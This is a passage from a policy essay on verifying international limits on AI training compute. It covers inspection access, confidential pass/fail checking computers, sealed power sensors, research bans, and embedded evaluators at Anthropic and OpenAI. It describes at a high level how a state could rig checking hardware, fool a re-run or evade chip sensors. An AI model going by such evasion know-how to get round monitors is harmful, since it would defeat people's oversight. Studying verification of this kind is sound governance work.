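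A low compute threshold increases the number of places inspectors must search, while conditions on training, or a requirement to get approval in advance, expose developers' secrets to inspectors. A conditional cap at 10^24 FLOP would require inspectors both to search widely and to read code closely.

At any threshold, national companies would have less to protect under a monopoly than under a cap as their old methods went out of date, because most new frontier methods would come from the international laboratory. Companies under a cap would have new secrets every year.

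### Access that reassures a rival also exposes the host

Governments have a military reason to refuse access as well as a commercial one. Daley takes this argument from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who set out to explain why arms control is so rare. A government needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal the rival's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access is both enough for the inspecting government and safe enough for the host, they will not agree, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

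Verification could expose a lot of sensitive information about State A. A register of its 50 sites, with their chips and network connections, would help anyone planning an air strike or a cyberattack. Inspectors who study how a site protects its records may also learn how a thief could reach the model weights. When State A declares a large training run, rivals learn roughly when to expect its next model. A reporting rule is meant to give that warning, but State A may still see it as a loss.

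Daley tests the argument on an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any run above a threshold in advance and let the other side monitor it. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive only narrowly specified records and compare them with lists of chips. It would ask to visit a site only when the evidence pointed to a violation.

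This limits what each side gives away, but it leaves more doubt. Daley mainly argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. Better AI tools would help the secretariat find violations in the records it already has, but also work out things the host never meant to reveal. If the host responds by sharing less, opponents of the agreement at home can use the remaining doubt to demand more access. State A also can't take back data it has already shared. A recording of its power use may look harmless when inspectors make it, but reveal a model's design to a better analyst three years later.

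A ban at 10^24 FLOP raises the minimum access a rival would accept, because the accounting must be much more exact than under a cap. A cap lets the host hold more back, but what the host does show is more valuable. Daley also warns against relying too heavily on the nuclear comparison. Some nuclear agreements rest on both sides accepting parity. A race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis, and a government that expects to win it has little reason to admit inspectors.

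### Checking without looking

Engineers have proposed several ways to ease this trade-off. The most ambitious is a computer that checks a laboratory's secrets and outputs only a pass or a fail. Under the cap, a laboratory would load its weights, data and code onto the computer, which would re-run a sample of the training, calculate the total compute used and output only whether it was below 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would not learn the number of parameters or tokens.

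A yes-or-no answer contains very little information, so nobody could copy a terabyte of weights by asking such questions. But a single answer could confirm that a laboratory uses a particular training method. Inspectors could also work out the approximate size of a training run if they could change the limit and ask again, because ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides would therefore have to fix the questions beforehand.

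Both sides would also have to trust the computer. State A would worry that it was secretly copying the weights, and the inspectors would worry that State A had rigged it to pass everything. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides physically guard. A small cluster is enough to repeat samples of training, but guards can't see a flaw built into a chip at the factory. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved research problems includes comparing a scan of a chip's layout with its published design and spotting code and data that a laboratory has written to fool the re-run.

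A conditional cap is also only as reliable as its tests for dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues describe existing tests as limited, and a perfectly confidential computer would not improve them. The ban and the simple cap avoid this problem because they depend on arithmetic instead of these tests.

Inspection under escort is much simpler. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a host to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. Such inspections suit a cap on the number of chips a country owns, since inspectors can count racks while the computers are logged off. They are much less useful for finding out what the chips have been doing, because most of that evidence is in the software.

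Monitoring equipment that both sides had examined could stay on site, record each server's power use in a sealed room, compare it with the declared work and send out only an alarm. Baker and colleagues think that the sensors could be added to existing chips, but the tamper-proof enclosures around the servers still have to be designed. When an alarm sounds, inspectors will want to see the recording, and State A must either show it or remain under suspicion. This would happen more often under a ban, because the finer measurements it requires produce more false alarms.

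Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the sensors and the security features on chips until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need relatively little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely more on these methods and less on hardware, which would put fewer secrets at risk from foreign equipment but involve more monitoring of private activity.

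### Watching researchers

The MIRI draft goes furthest in this direction. It would limit training runs and also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on more efficient training methods.

Inspectors can't police algorithmic research by watching chips. One of State A's chips could run the largest of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on algorithmic progress in about 17 minutes, and some research needs only a whiteboard. The MIRI draft therefore relies on legal prohibition, backed by whistleblowers and the kind of interviews the American consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid.

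It is hard to say how well interviews would work. Baker and colleagues note that this depends on whether the people interviewed can lie without giving themselves away. Better lie detection might help, but a government could easily abuse it. A secret effort by five theorists would also have far fewer potential informants than a data centre.

The line between legal and illegal research would also be hard to draw. A team that finds a cheaper way to train a medical model has probably found a cheaper way to train other models. MIRI calls the restrictions narrowly targeted, but a cautious university might stop a whole research programme rather than ask two governments whether it was allowed.

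The MIRI draft admits that the agreement would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", could leak sensitive information, and would require the United States to give up its lead in AI. It argues that carrying on as now is worse, because governments could use more powerful AI for mass surveillance and police-state oppression. A halt would remove that risk of tyranny while creating a smaller one. MIRI says that bans are not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but it considers superintelligence uniquely dangerous and even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

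This is a reasonable defence against the charge that an agreement is worse than none, but it is weaker support for the claim that an agreement must restrict research. A cap at 10^27 FLOP could work without such restrictions for longer, because a violator would still need a large cluster even after years of better algorithms. Someone who fears extinction less than MIRI does, or fears surveillance more, might accept weaker protection in return for leaving researchers alone.

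The agreement would also concentrate power. Through the Executive Council, the United States and China would hold the register of chips, approve training runs and decide which research was too dangerous. Baker and colleagues recommend two safeguards that would help: requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action, and limiting verification to large-scale computing. A ban at 10^24 FLOP could adopt the first safeguard but not the second.

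### Evaluators inside AI companies

Nobody has tried foreign inspection of an AI laboratory, but in late 2026 two companies let outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six visitors work on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can remove material in agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

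Anthropic says it can't make all its safety evidence public because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive evidence, and an inspector would need that same information to enforce a cap.

METR's first major report under these conditions, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company may want to remove. The evaluators were free to give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could disclose this and list, in general terms, much of what was missing.

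A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full version. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused because he said the missing material could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a decision not to publish material does not justify withholding it from a committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. A rival government should expect more trouble getting such a report than this friendly parliament had.

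OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request to see more. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, and Transluce says the pilot is not comparable to that.

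The rules on talking to staff are particularly strict. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

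Apollo Research can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's own summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

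Even these terms are better than those of an ordinary contract. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the results before publication (METR, 2026).

### Why a company's consent is different

METR and Apollo examine how models behave and how a company manages them. In Baker and colleagues' terms, this mostly helps show whether declared work complies with a rule. The evaluators do not search for secret data centres or try to account for every chip. Six people may be enough to study one company's training methods, but they could not do the counting that a cap requires at 50 sites, let alone verify a ban.

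A company also chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. Such ties may make a company more willing to share secrets, but a rival state would see them as a reason to disbelieve the evaluator's report.

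If METR's staff leaked Anthropic's methods, Anthropic could end the arrangement and probably sue. An inspector from a rival state could do damage just by reporting State A's methods to their own government. State A could expel the inspector, but the rival would keep the methods. A neutral inspectorate would help, but only if it could prevent theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information and treats both incidents as near-misses. An inspectorate holding the secrets of every frontier laboratory would attract far more capable attackers.

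Redactions would cause a different problem. Readers of METR's report can decide to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic removed. A government that had stopped its own large training runs in return for State A's promise would want to see what State A had redacted, or have someone it trusted see it. Under a cap, if State A alone decided which training information to withhold, it could withhold the evidence that shows whether it exceeded the limit.

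Inspectors' right to describe what a host has withheld could still work well in a treaty. Apollo and Transluce can both report when OpenAI turns down a request, which hurts OpenAI's reputation somewhat. A treaty could go further and make refusal a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a real violation. Making refusal a breach would be fairer to State A under a cap, where inspectors could ask for the records of a few large runs, than under a ban, where they might want the records of almost any cluster in the country.
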